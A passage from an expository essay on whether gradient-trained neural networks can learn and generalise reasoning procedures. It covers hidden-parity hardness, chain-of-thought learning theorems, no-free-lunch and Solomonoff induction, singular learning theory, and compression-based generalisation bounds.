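The kernel limit also cannot explain how circuits form. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the limit's assumptions, which include an infinitesimal learning rate and parameters that barely move from their initial values. The features, meaning the quantities that the hidden units compute, therefore stay essentially as random as they were at the start. Training changes only how the network combines them. A network has to change its hidden layers to develop a new reasoning circuit, and the kernel limit rules this out by assumption.

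### A parity hidden among 100 bits

Parity problems show how hard it can be to learn new features. Suppose each input consists of 100 random bits and the label says whether the number of ones among ten particular bits is odd. The learner is given the inputs and labels, but not the positions of those ten bits. Nine exclusive-or gates compute the answer, so a tiny network can represent it. There are 100! / (10! × 90!), or about 1.7 × 10^13, possible sets of ten bits.

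In principle, about 44 labels are enough to distinguish 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, because each label carries one bit of information. Gaussian elimination can also find the answer quickly. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, one for each bit that might matter, and solving a little over 100 such equations takes roughly a million operations.

Gradient descent has trouble with this problem because getting closer to the right subset of bits doesn't improve the network's accuracy. Suppose a network computes the parity of nine of the ten bits. The tenth bit is random and flips the label half the time, so the network is right only half the time. The same is true for every other wrong subset.

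Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient, the list of all the derivatives. They asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights would change if a different candidate were the right one. For candidates that are uncorrelated with each other, as parities are, they proved that

average squared change ≤ G² / number of candidates

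G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 1.7 × 10^13 candidate sets of ten bits, the part of the gradient that depends on which set is correct has a typical size of at most G divided by 4.2 million. Training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, and the random error in that estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. A batch would need roughly 10^13 examples for the error to be as small as that part of the gradient.

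The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't remove it. G can grow with the network, but the number of candidates grows much faster with the number of bits. In the experiment, any subset of d bits could be the relevant one, which gives 2^d candidates. The experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 10 × d units, easily enough to represent the answer. At about d = 30, with a billion candidates, accuracy did not rise above chance in a reasonable training time.

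An older argument reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of methods. In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, a learning algorithm can request averages over the data, such as how often bit 7 agrees with the label, and receives each with a small error. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches fits this model because each derivative is an average over examples.

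If a query measures a quantity between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most 1. If the answers are accurate to within 0.001, at most a million candidates can have a correlation large enough to detect, because a million squares of 0.001 add up to 1. An answer that looks like chance therefore rules out at most a million candidates. Working through 1.7 × 10^13 candidates takes about 17 million queries, and each query needs about a million examples to reach that accuracy.

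A modern computer could manage that total, and it could also try every subset. The argument is serious because the number of subsets grows so fast. With 20 hidden bits among 200, there are 1.6 × 10^27 candidate subsets.

### What gradient descent does on small parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on parities small enough to learn, with 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network configurations, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and several loss functions. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, though less reliably with small batches. The largest of these problems has 27,405 candidate subsets, while the example with 10 relevant bits among 100 has about 600 million times as many.

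The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the number of bits, k is the number of relevant ones and α is a small constant. This is close to the limit that the statistical-query argument sets. For larger n, the growth became steeper.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that the network was not searching blindly, even though accuracy stayed at chance for most of each run and then rose abruptly. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Widening the network would be like running more blind searches in parallel, which should keep reducing the training time, but beyond a certain width the training time stopped falling. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples the network saw.

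"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" found that the network makes steady progress that doesn't show in the loss. At the initial weights, the derivatives for the relevant bits differ slightly in size from those for the irrelevant ones, and training gradually amplifies the difference. For one simple starting point, with k relevant bits among n, the gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2). Leaving out constant factors, that is 1/30 for 3 bits among 30 and one billionth for 10 among 100. Detecting a gap of one billionth takes about 10^18 examples. So gradient descent is more orderly than guessing, but the number of examples it needs still grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits.

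Small networks can only succeed here by learning features. Barak and colleagues show that a method with D fixed features can fit every candidate parity only if D × R² is roughly as large as the number of candidates, where R is the norm of the output weight vector and each input's feature vector has norm at most 1. For parities of 10 bits among 100, D × R² must be at least 4 × 10^12 to get the loss on every candidate down to half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. This bound applies to the neural tangent kernel, whose features are fixed. A two-layer network that changes its hidden units can represent any one of these parities with ten of them.

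### Targets with partial credit

Many useful functions are kinder to gradient descent than parity. In 2021, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and colleagues described functions with a "staircase" structure. Writing each bit as +1 or −1, so that a product of bits gives their parity, an example is

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

The last term is again the parity of ten bits, but the earlier terms build up to it one bit at a time. The first term correlates with a single bit, so the gradient immediately shows that x₁ matters. Once some hidden units respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a clear derivative for the weight on x₂, and each later term does the same for the next bit. If there are 100 bits in total, there are at most 100 candidates at each stage. That makes 955 candidates over ten stages, compared with 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten bits when the last term stands alone.

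The 2021 theorem covers a special training procedure that adjusts layers and weights in a prescribed order. In 2023 Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proposed a measure called the leap, the largest number of new input bits that the network must learn to use at once. They conjectured that the training time for n input bits grows as n² when the leap is 1 or 2, and as n to the power of the leap when it is larger. They proved a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks, under technical conditions.

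| Function of 100 bits | Leap | Conjectured growth at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The staircase above | 1 | 10^4 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10^6 |
| The parity of ten bits alone | 10 | 10^20 |

A believer in scaling can reasonably say that language resembles a staircase, and Branwen's account of a model that progresses from letter frequencies to sensible sentences describes something similar. But that account covers the early stages and does not show that every reasoning procedure has such a staircase leading to it. Barak and colleagues leave open how far tasks in language processing and programming contain parity-like searches.

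### A network that can learn whatever is learnable

One theorem seems to prove nearly everything that a proponent of scaling needs. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that if some algorithm can solve a learning task in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then a neural network of polynomial size, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a polynomial number of steps, can solve it with almost the same accuracy. If humans learn to reason by some efficient process from a manageable amount of experience, the theorem covers that process too, provided we can state reasoning as a learning task of this kind.

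The proof builds a computer inside the network and uses gradient descent to write to its memory. One part of the network reproduces a Boolean circuit. Its units use an activation function with flat stretches, and their inputs always land on those stretches, so every derivative is zero and training doesn't change the circuit. Another part consists of memory cells, each storing a bit in the size or sign of certain weights. The circuit controls which cells have non-zero derivatives, and therefore which weights the next training step changes.

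To learn the hidden parity, the network stores each example as it arrives. One version of the construction uses 2 × n × T memory cells to store T examples of n bits, or 40,000 cells for 200 examples of 100 bits. Once there are enough examples, the circuit runs Gaussian elimination on them and connects the result to the output. The network can thus learn the parity of 10 bits among 100 from about 200 training examples.

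This doesn't contradict the statistical-query argument, because each step uses a single example, whose details the network can store. Averaging over many examples destroys those details. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full data, with even a tiny amount of random noise in each update, cannot learn random parities in polynomial time. Language-model training averages the gradient over up to millions of tokens at each step, which puts it closer to the case where the universality proof fails.

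This theorem has the form a sceptic asked for, that gradient descent on neural networks learns to reason, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to do the same. A person has built the learning algorithm into the initial weights, and gradient descent only provides storage. A randomly initialised transformer contains no such algorithm. Abbe and Sandon call the setup "in many ways unreasonable". In the noise-tolerant version, the learning rate is about 10^83, chosen so that each step overshoots the minimum. They also sketch how a more conventional network might work, but it too would start with carefully chosen weights.

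The person building the network does not have to know the right algorithm for the task, because the network can emulate a general-purpose learner that succeeds on anything learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on resources. The obvious way to build such a learner is to run many candidate programs and keep the ones that predict well, but this again requires an infeasible search through programs.

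The theorem does limit the argument against scaling. The claim that gradient descent on neural networks can never learn some efficiently learnable skill is false without a condition on the initial weights, the batch size or the noise.

### Learning with the steps written out

The hidden parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate results. Suppose each example shows the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to ten. The first of these nine steps combines two input bits, and each later step combines the previous result with one new bit. A learner that knows only that each step combines two items has 4,950 pairs to consider at the first step. Each result adds one more item to choose from, so by the ninth step there are 5,778 pairs. The total over all nine steps is 48,234 pairs, compared with 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets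 of ten bits.

The gradient signal is correspondingly stronger. With 4,950 candidates, the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows the informative part of the gradient to be up to about G/70, which is large enough to detect with a batch of several thousand examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed a similar benefit with images. Each example consisted of k small pictures, each showing a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. One network learned only from this label, while another also learned from labels for the individual pictures. The network with the extra labels did far better after 2,500 training steps than the other did after 20,000. When k was large enough, the network without the extra labels made no progress.

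Several theorems make the benefit of written steps precise for text-like sequences. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua, 2022) proves that a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, can learn parity efficiently if its training sequences include the intermediate results. The result extends to any task that splits into a polynomial number of simple steps, each depending on a fixed number of earlier results. Such tasks include everything a polynomial-size Boolean circuit can compute.

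Eran Malach showed in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, given enough intermediate tokens in the training data. Training a linear predictor is a well-understood problem with no bad local minima, so the optimisation difficulty largely disappears. The complexity is instead in the training text, which has to break the computation into steps simple enough for a linear rule.

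Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended the result to transformers in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the hidden parity in a single gradient update if it is given the correct earlier steps while learning each new one. They also showed that without intermediate results, any gradient method of limited precision needs a very large number of updates. A fixed part of their transformer already computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

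In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), Nirmit Joshi, Gal Vardi and colleagues asked how much data such learning takes. They assume that the same rule produces every token in the chain, so each step is another demonstration of that rule and the number of examples needed does not grow with the chain's length. If the learner sees only questions and final answers, learning can become computationally intractable even for simple rules, under standard hardness assumptions. Their theorems apply to methods that find a rule consistent with the data, and these need not be gradient descent.

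### Continuing past the steps shown

A model trained on short worked solutions may later have to write longer ones. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes when it can do so in a simplified setting. Each task gives the model L noisy examples of a linear rule with D unknown coefficients. The worked solution is a sequence of K estimates of those coefficients, produced by gradient descent. The model learns to predict each estimate from the previous one, and at test time it applies the learned update repeatedly to a new task.

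With M training tasks, and in the limit of large D, L and M, they find that the model recovers the true update rule when

(M / D) × (K − 1) > the larger of 1 and D / L

The factor is K − 1 because every chain begins at zero, so its first step contains no information about how to update a non-zero estimate. For 100 coefficients and 200 examples per task, the model needs more than about 100 training tasks if each has two steps, but only about 10 if each has eleven. With 50 examples per task, both numbers double. Above this threshold, the model continues to apply the correct procedure for more steps than its training chains contained.

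Below the threshold, longer reasoning can make the answer worse. In one regime, each step adds error that the model never corrects, and the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. In another, each step magnifies the existing error, which then grows exponentially. When each task has few examples, adding more worked steps to the training data can at first increase the error on long chains. The exact results assume a one-layer linear attention model with a single trainable matrix, and they describe the weights that minimise the training loss, not how gradient descent reaches them. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same qualitative behaviour in experiments with fully trained attention models, including some with standard softmax.

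### The globality barrier

Being able to write steps is not enough for learning. Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues make this point in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). They define the "globality" of a task as, roughly, the smallest number of input tokens that a learner has to consider together to predict the answer better than chance. The parity of ten hidden bits has a globality of ten, since any nine of them give no information about the parity. Another task is to tell whether a shuffled list of links forms one ring of 24 points or two rings of 12. Any 11 links look alike in both cases, so a learner has to combine at least 12.

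"How Far Can Transformers Reason?" argues that ordinary transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks of high globality, such as combining long chains of syllogisms, from a random start. This limit is called the globality barrier. The evidence consists of experiments and of proofs that need additional assumptions, so the claim is less secure than the statistical-query bound for parity.

Training a model to write suitable intermediate steps breaks the barrier, because each step can have low globality even when the whole task does not. Giving the model space for steps without training it on what to write there is not enough to break it. For the rings, a model can write down a starting point and follow the links one at a time until it returns, so each step requires only the current point and one matching link. Some step formats work only on problems like those in training, but a format in which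 each step depends only on the previous state and the original question helped models solve longer problems.

Informal arguments often conflate what a transformer can compute with what it can learn. Chain of thought increases what it can compute, but the theorems on learning also assume training data that show the model which steps to take.

### Where the steps come from

Human writing contains many worked steps. Textbooks solve equations line by line, mathematicians publish proofs, and programmers explain their code. Developers also commission worked solutions and train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, a practice Takanami and Pehlevan mention. Reinforcement learning on final answers can work without worked steps, but the theorems above do not cover it.

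The theorems assume much tidier data than the reasoning people write down. In the parity results, the inputs are uniformly random, and every chain shows every intermediate result in the same format and order. Each step depends on only a few earlier items. People skip steps they find obvious, present results in a different order from how they found them, and often do the hardest part without writing anything down.

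Random mistakes in the steps are a minor problem. If one in ten of the shown results is wrong, the correlation between the correct pair and the shown result falls from 1 to 0.8, and the correlations for the other pairs stay at zero. Omissions are a much bigger problem. The table counts the candidates in the parity example when the text shows only some of the intermediate results.

| Results shown in the training text | Most items combined in one step | Candidates over all steps |
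|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2 | 48,234 |
| After 4, 7 and 10 bits | 4 | 12 million |
| After 5 and 10 bits | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| Only the final answer | 10 | 17 trillion |

The amount of training needed depends mainly on the largest gap between one intermediate result shown in the text and the next. A proponent of scaling can therefore argue that human text is detailed enough for most gaps to be small, and that a model with many skills can cross wider ones because it doesn't have to learn every small step from scratch. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has proved either for real text. Even with more detailed text, the theorems would explain only how a network learns a procedure whose steps someone has already found and written down, not how it would find steps that nobody has found.

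## Showing that the learned procedure holds on new cases

A lookup table of the training examples would answer all of them correctly but be useless on anything else. Step 3 of the argument therefore requires generalisation, meaning that the procedure gradient descent finds from a finite sample must also give correct results on new cases. The classical explanation of why this happens does not work for large networks.

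### One network, real labels and random ones

The classical explanation comes from statistical learning theory, which bounds the gap between a model's error on its training sample and its error on new data from the same source. The bound depends on capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit any sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that lower capacity gives a tighter bound. A class that can fit only a few of the possible labellings is unlikely to fit the sample by luck. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, and for modern networks the bounds are vacuous, meaning they allow any error at all.

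*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed with a simple experiment that capacity can't be the explanation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They trained each network twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on labels drawn at random. The table gives results for two designs, both trained without added measures against overfitting. Inception is a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. In the fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below.

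| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

When trained on random labels, the Inception network could memorise all 50,000 of them. When trained on the true labels, it classified most new photographs correctly, whereas guessing would get 10 per cent right. Its size, design and training method were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference without reference to the data. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

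Standard remedies for overfitting explain little of Inception's accuracy on new photographs. Randomly cropping images and penalising large weights raised it only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

The design of the network explains more. The fully connected network fits the true labels as well as Inception but classifies only about half of the new photographs correctly. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and the two designs lead training to different ones. This preference among equally good fits is the network's inductive bias. To explain generalisation, we have to identify this bias and show why it suits the data.

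### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

No inductive bias suits every possible problem. David Wolpert proved the best-known result of this kind in 1996. He showed that every learner is right on exactly half of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all ways of labelling the inputs with 0 or 1. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses this result.

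For example, suppose a learner has seen the labels of six of the eight possible three-bit inputs. The other two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all four possibilities agree with the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last. It averages one right out of two, and a larger network or a better training method can't change that average.

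A proof of step 3 therefore needs some assumption about the world. The theorem does not rule out a learner that does well on every problem people care about, because it averages over all labellings, and almost none of those have a pattern. Counting short programs shows how rare patterns are. At most one in 2^(k−1) bit strings has a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself, so fewer than one in 500,000 labellings of 1,000 items can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, under which no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of random labels.

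### A shared preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are very different from random ones. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. They argue that real data have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward low complexity too. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also uses Kolmogorov complexity, to weight environments.

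They use trained networks to compress the labels in datasets. Writing down one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, a standard coding method can store the labels in about 7,600 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network. On most of the datasets they tried, this total was far fewer bits than writing the labels out directly.

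Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one image per row and one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised well, although the images look nothing like photographs. They also measured the probability GPT-3 assigns to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formula became longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 were more strongly biased towards short formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced simple sequences of ten symbols far more often than complicated ones.

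These results support only a loose shared bias toward simplicity. GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, so its preference may come from that data. The untrained models are better evidence about the design, but simplicity in that test meant little more than repetition. The sequence 0101010101 counts as simple because it repeats a block of two symbols. A network can favour repetition without favouring short programs in general. For example, a very short program can compute the parity of ten hidden bits among 100, but ordinary gradient descent can't find it in a reasonable time. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the limited computation in each pass also keeps transformers from running many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

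Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explaining generalisation by the simplicity of the solutions that networks find. The classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of functions, fixed in advance. Newer accounts instead call an individual solution simple if it has properties such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links these properties to generalisation, and that calling them "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a routine use of Occam's razor. The missing premise is that the patterns in the world are simple in the same sense as the solutions that networks prefer. Experiments like those of Goldblum and colleagues can support that premise for the kinds of data they test, but they don't prove it.

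### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out what an ideal preference for simplicity could achieve. His predictor considers every possible program and gives each one a weight:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

The predictor discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, in proportion to their weights. Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only ones. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent.

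The guarantee compares Solomonoff's predictor with any other predictor that a computer could run. If the rival's shortest program has K bits, then on every sequence

total loss of Solomonoff's predictor ≤ total loss of the rival + K × ln 2 nats

For a rival of 1,000 bits, the difference is at most 693 nats, however long the sequence is, or 0.0007 nats per symbol over a million symbols. If the rival predicts the sequence perfectly, Solomonoff's predictor can give the correct symbol a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, because each time adds at least one bit to the difference.

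*Deep learning as program synthesis* warns that some popular proofs of Solomonoff's optimality are circular because they assume that the data are simple. The inequality above assumes nothing about where the data come from. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because on patternless data the rivals do no better than guessing, so matching them gives no advantage.

No computer can run this predictor exactly. One has to run a program to find out what it will print next, and some programs run forever without printing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. A time limit on each program solves this problem but still leaves an exponential number of programs to try.

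The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between them. A 500-bit translator can change a program's weight by a factor of 2^500, which matters a great deal when data are scarce but not in the long run.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

In January 2026, Zach Furman published the hypothesis that deep learning is a search for simple programs. He treats training as a computationally feasible approximation to this ideal. He defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which handles only a few inputs. His most direct evidence is that researchers have found such structures inside trained networks, including one that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition.

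The hypothesis would explain the random-label experiment. A fairly short program that recognises fur, wheels and so on can produce the true labels. Training finds that program, and it works on new photographs. No short program can produce random labels, so the network ends up with something like a lookup table.

Furman names two problems that must be solved before this idea can become a theorem. One is defining what a program is in a network, since programs are discrete and weights vary continuously. We can't tell which program a network has learned from its input–output function, because a lookup table and a real method for modular addition give identical answers on a finite set of numbers. Dividing the space of weights into one region per program doesn't work either, because a smooth path can connect the weights for two different programs, with no natural point at which to say the program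 has changed.

The other problem is explaining why gradient descent should find a good program, or a short one. It avoids trying programs one after another by using only the slope of the loss at its current position, and the loss does not measure program length. Furman tentatively suggests that programs with shared parts may lie close together in the space of weights, with simple ones on the way to complex ones, so that training can build a program up in stages. That resembles the staircase functions that gradient descent learns easily. He calls this explanation speculative.

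One reader of the essay, a researcher trained in program synthesis, objected that the claim was close to trivial, since programs are functions and all learning fits functions to data. Furman replied that polynomial regression also fits functions, but it searches only a narrow class chosen by a person. Deep learning searches a class that contains nearly every efficient program, and Furman found it surprising that this search succeeds.

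Another reader pointed out that a network with its weights is already a program, and that all networks of one design have the same length. On this view, generalisation depends on whether the function is simple. Furman answered that training acts on the implementation. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function and still have different derivatives, so gradient descent will update them differently. He therefore wants a middle level, an "effective program", between the weights and the function. This is a good reason to want such a concept, but he accepts that nobody has defined it precisely.

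The hardest cases for the hypothesis are short programs that training does not find. A reader raised hidden parities, and Furman added pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that no fast algorithm can tell their outputs from random ones. A network of moderate size can compute such a function. If gradient descent could learn it quickly, training would be a fast way to tell its outputs from random ones, and the cryptography would fail. Solomonoff's predictor would learn the function from few examples. Furman concedes a substantial gap between gradient descent and Solomonoff's predictor. So the hypothesis can hold only for short programs that training can reach in stages, and nobody has shown that the programs for general reasoning are among them.

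Network design and data preparation both affect results, as the accuracies of 86 and 52 per cent on CIFAR-10 show. This is a further objection, because both should matter little if networks had a universal preference for short programs. The reader who raised it suggested that the choice of programming language may be responsible, since that choice matters more when data are scarce. A network's design would then act like a language in which some programs are shorter than others. That is plausible, but it weakens the prediction, because "simple" now means simple for this design, and experiments are again needed to find out whether that matches the problem.

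### Singular learning theory

Furman hopes to make the hypothesis precise with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, as they do in neural networks. For example, in the two-parameter network v × w × x, w has no effect when v is 0.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability a region of settings receives depends on how well its best setting fits the data and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Gradient descent instead follows a single path through the space of weights.

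The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. Suppose a single parameter w has a best value of 0. If the loss is w², the settings within 0.0001 of the best loss run from −0.01 to 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means that the solution depends on few finely tuned parameters.

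Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = n × L + λ × log n

Here L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The region's probability is proportional to e^(−F). The term n × L penalises poor fit, and λ × log n penalises fine tuning. Because n grows faster than log n, fit matters more as data accumulate.

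Suppose one region contains a rough rule with a loss of 0.20 nats and λ = 20, and another contains a more exact procedure with a loss of 0.15 nats and λ = 100.

| Examples | F of the rough rule | F of the exact procedure | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 841 | Rough rule |
| 10,000 | 2,184 | 2,421 | Rough rule |
| 15,430 | 3,279 | 3,279 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 20,230 | 16,151 | Exact procedure |

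The preference switches from the rough rule to the exact procedure where 0.05 × n = 80 × log n, at about 15,430 examples. At 15,000 examples, the formula gives odds of more than 200 million to one for the rough rule. At 16,000, it gives odds of more than 100 billion to one for the exact procedure. A learner of this kind would therefore appear to acquire the procedure suddenly, even though the data grew steadily.

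If two solutions fit equally well, the Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower λ. A memorised table probably needs many finely tuned parameters, since each stored answer has to be right, while a rule can need fewer. Watanabe also proved, under technical conditions, that the learner's extra loss on new data averages about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 100 and 100,000 examples, that is 0.001 nats. The theorem links generalisation to a property of the solution and not only to the size of the class, which is the kind of result Sterkenburg and colleagues find missing.

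However, nobody trains large networks by Bayesian updating. In replies to readers, Furman suggests why gradient descent might also favour low λ. Where changing the weights has no effect, the derivative is zero, so nothing pushes training out of the flat region. Bayesian updating also favours flat regions, but because of their volume. The two methods can still give completely different results, as they do on hidden parities. Unlike Bayesian updating, gradient descent also depends on the order in which it learns things, since early features determine what it can learn later. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman guesses that there is a good chance the Bayesian account is about 80 per cent of the explanation, but nobody has proved a bound on the rest.

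A low λ is also not the same as a short program. Furman warns against calling low-λ solutions simple and then concluding that networks prefer simplicity, which is close to the mistake that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. To use algorithmic information theory here, the study of program length that grew out of Solomonoff's work, researchers would have to relate λ to program length. One reader proposed comparing Solomonoff's weight for a function, roughly the chance that a computer running random bits would compute it, with the chance that a network with random weights would compute it. If any function with an efficient program of K bits had a chance of at least 2^(−10K) under random weights, a Bayesian learner would lose at most 10 × K bits in total against that program, and Solomonoff's guarantee would carry over with a worse constant. Furman mentions work in this direction on a toy learning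 machine. Even a full proof would leave open whether the guarantee extends from Bayesian learning to gradient descent.

### Guarantees from compression

Another approach leaves aside how training chose its solution and asks only how short a description the finished network has. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

K is the length in bits of the compressed network, and n is the number of training examples. A single network chosen before seeing the data is unlikely to perform much better on a large sample than on new cases. To cover every network at once, the proof divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible descriptions and gives shorter ones a larger share. The coding scheme must be fixed before training.

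The formula gives no useful guarantee for the Inception network unless the network is compressed. At 32 bits per parameter, K is about 53 million. With 50,000 examples, the last term is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would require compressing the network to about 1,400 bits. The formula also distinguishes between the two training runs, which capacity could not do. The network trained on random labels has an error of 0 on its training images and about 90 per cent on new ones. If the bound holds with 99 per cent probability, that network can't have a description shorter than about 117,000 bits.

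Goldblum and colleagues found that a bound of this type nearly matched the measured error of the convolutional networks trained on tables. The bound does not fully answer the objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues, though, because the theorem works for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives short descriptions to complicated networks. The theorem certifies a network that turns out to be compressible, but it does not explain why training produces such networks.

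Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues obtained the first bounds of this kind for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). This required two changes. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability near zero, so they capped the loss by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction. They also trained the models in a form that compresses well. The weights start from random values that a short program can regenerate, and training changes them only through a much smaller set of numbers, which is then rounded and encoded.

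A small GPT-2 model has a proven loss of at most 12.1 bits per token on new documents. Guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is loose. A predictor that knows only how common each token is could do at least as well, and ordinary GPT-2 models of that size reach between 4 and 5 bits. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting each token, rather than each document, as a data point, which makes the sample size n much larger.

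In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues study how such bounds change as models grow, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the description takes 4/20 = 0.2 bits per training token at every model size, so this part of the bound stays constant. Two other parts shrink because a larger model's loss varies less from token to token and rounding its weights to a few bits degrades it less. The bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data therefore tightens with scale, whereas the simplest classical bounds suggest that larger networks are more prone to overfitting.

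A test on text held back from training gives a much tighter practical guarantee than a compression bound does, and it needs no compression because the model had no chance to fit that text. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if someone picks the best of 100 million models by their results on 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's measured error will, with 99 per cent probability, be less than 3.4 percentage points from its true error. The compression bounds are still useful because they rule out the possibility that the model only memorised. A model that had only stored its training text could not have so short a description and predict that text so well.

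Neither kind of guarantee extends to new kinds of problem. The bound for documents assumes that training documents and new ones are independent draws from the same source. The bounds that count tokens are narrower, covering only the other tokens that might have followed the passages in the training text. Both also limit only an average, which a rare kind of problem barely affects and a kind absent from the source doesn't affect at all. The same guarantee can therefore hold whether a network learned a general method or a set of special cases that covers the source.

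## Checking trained networks for reasoning circuits

The theorems leave open whether ordinary training ever produces a general reasoning procedure. Researchers can answer that for one network at a time by training it and working out what its weights compute. The most complete example is a small transformer that learned to add.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. When a sum reaches 113, you subtract 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 18 comes after 17.

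The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

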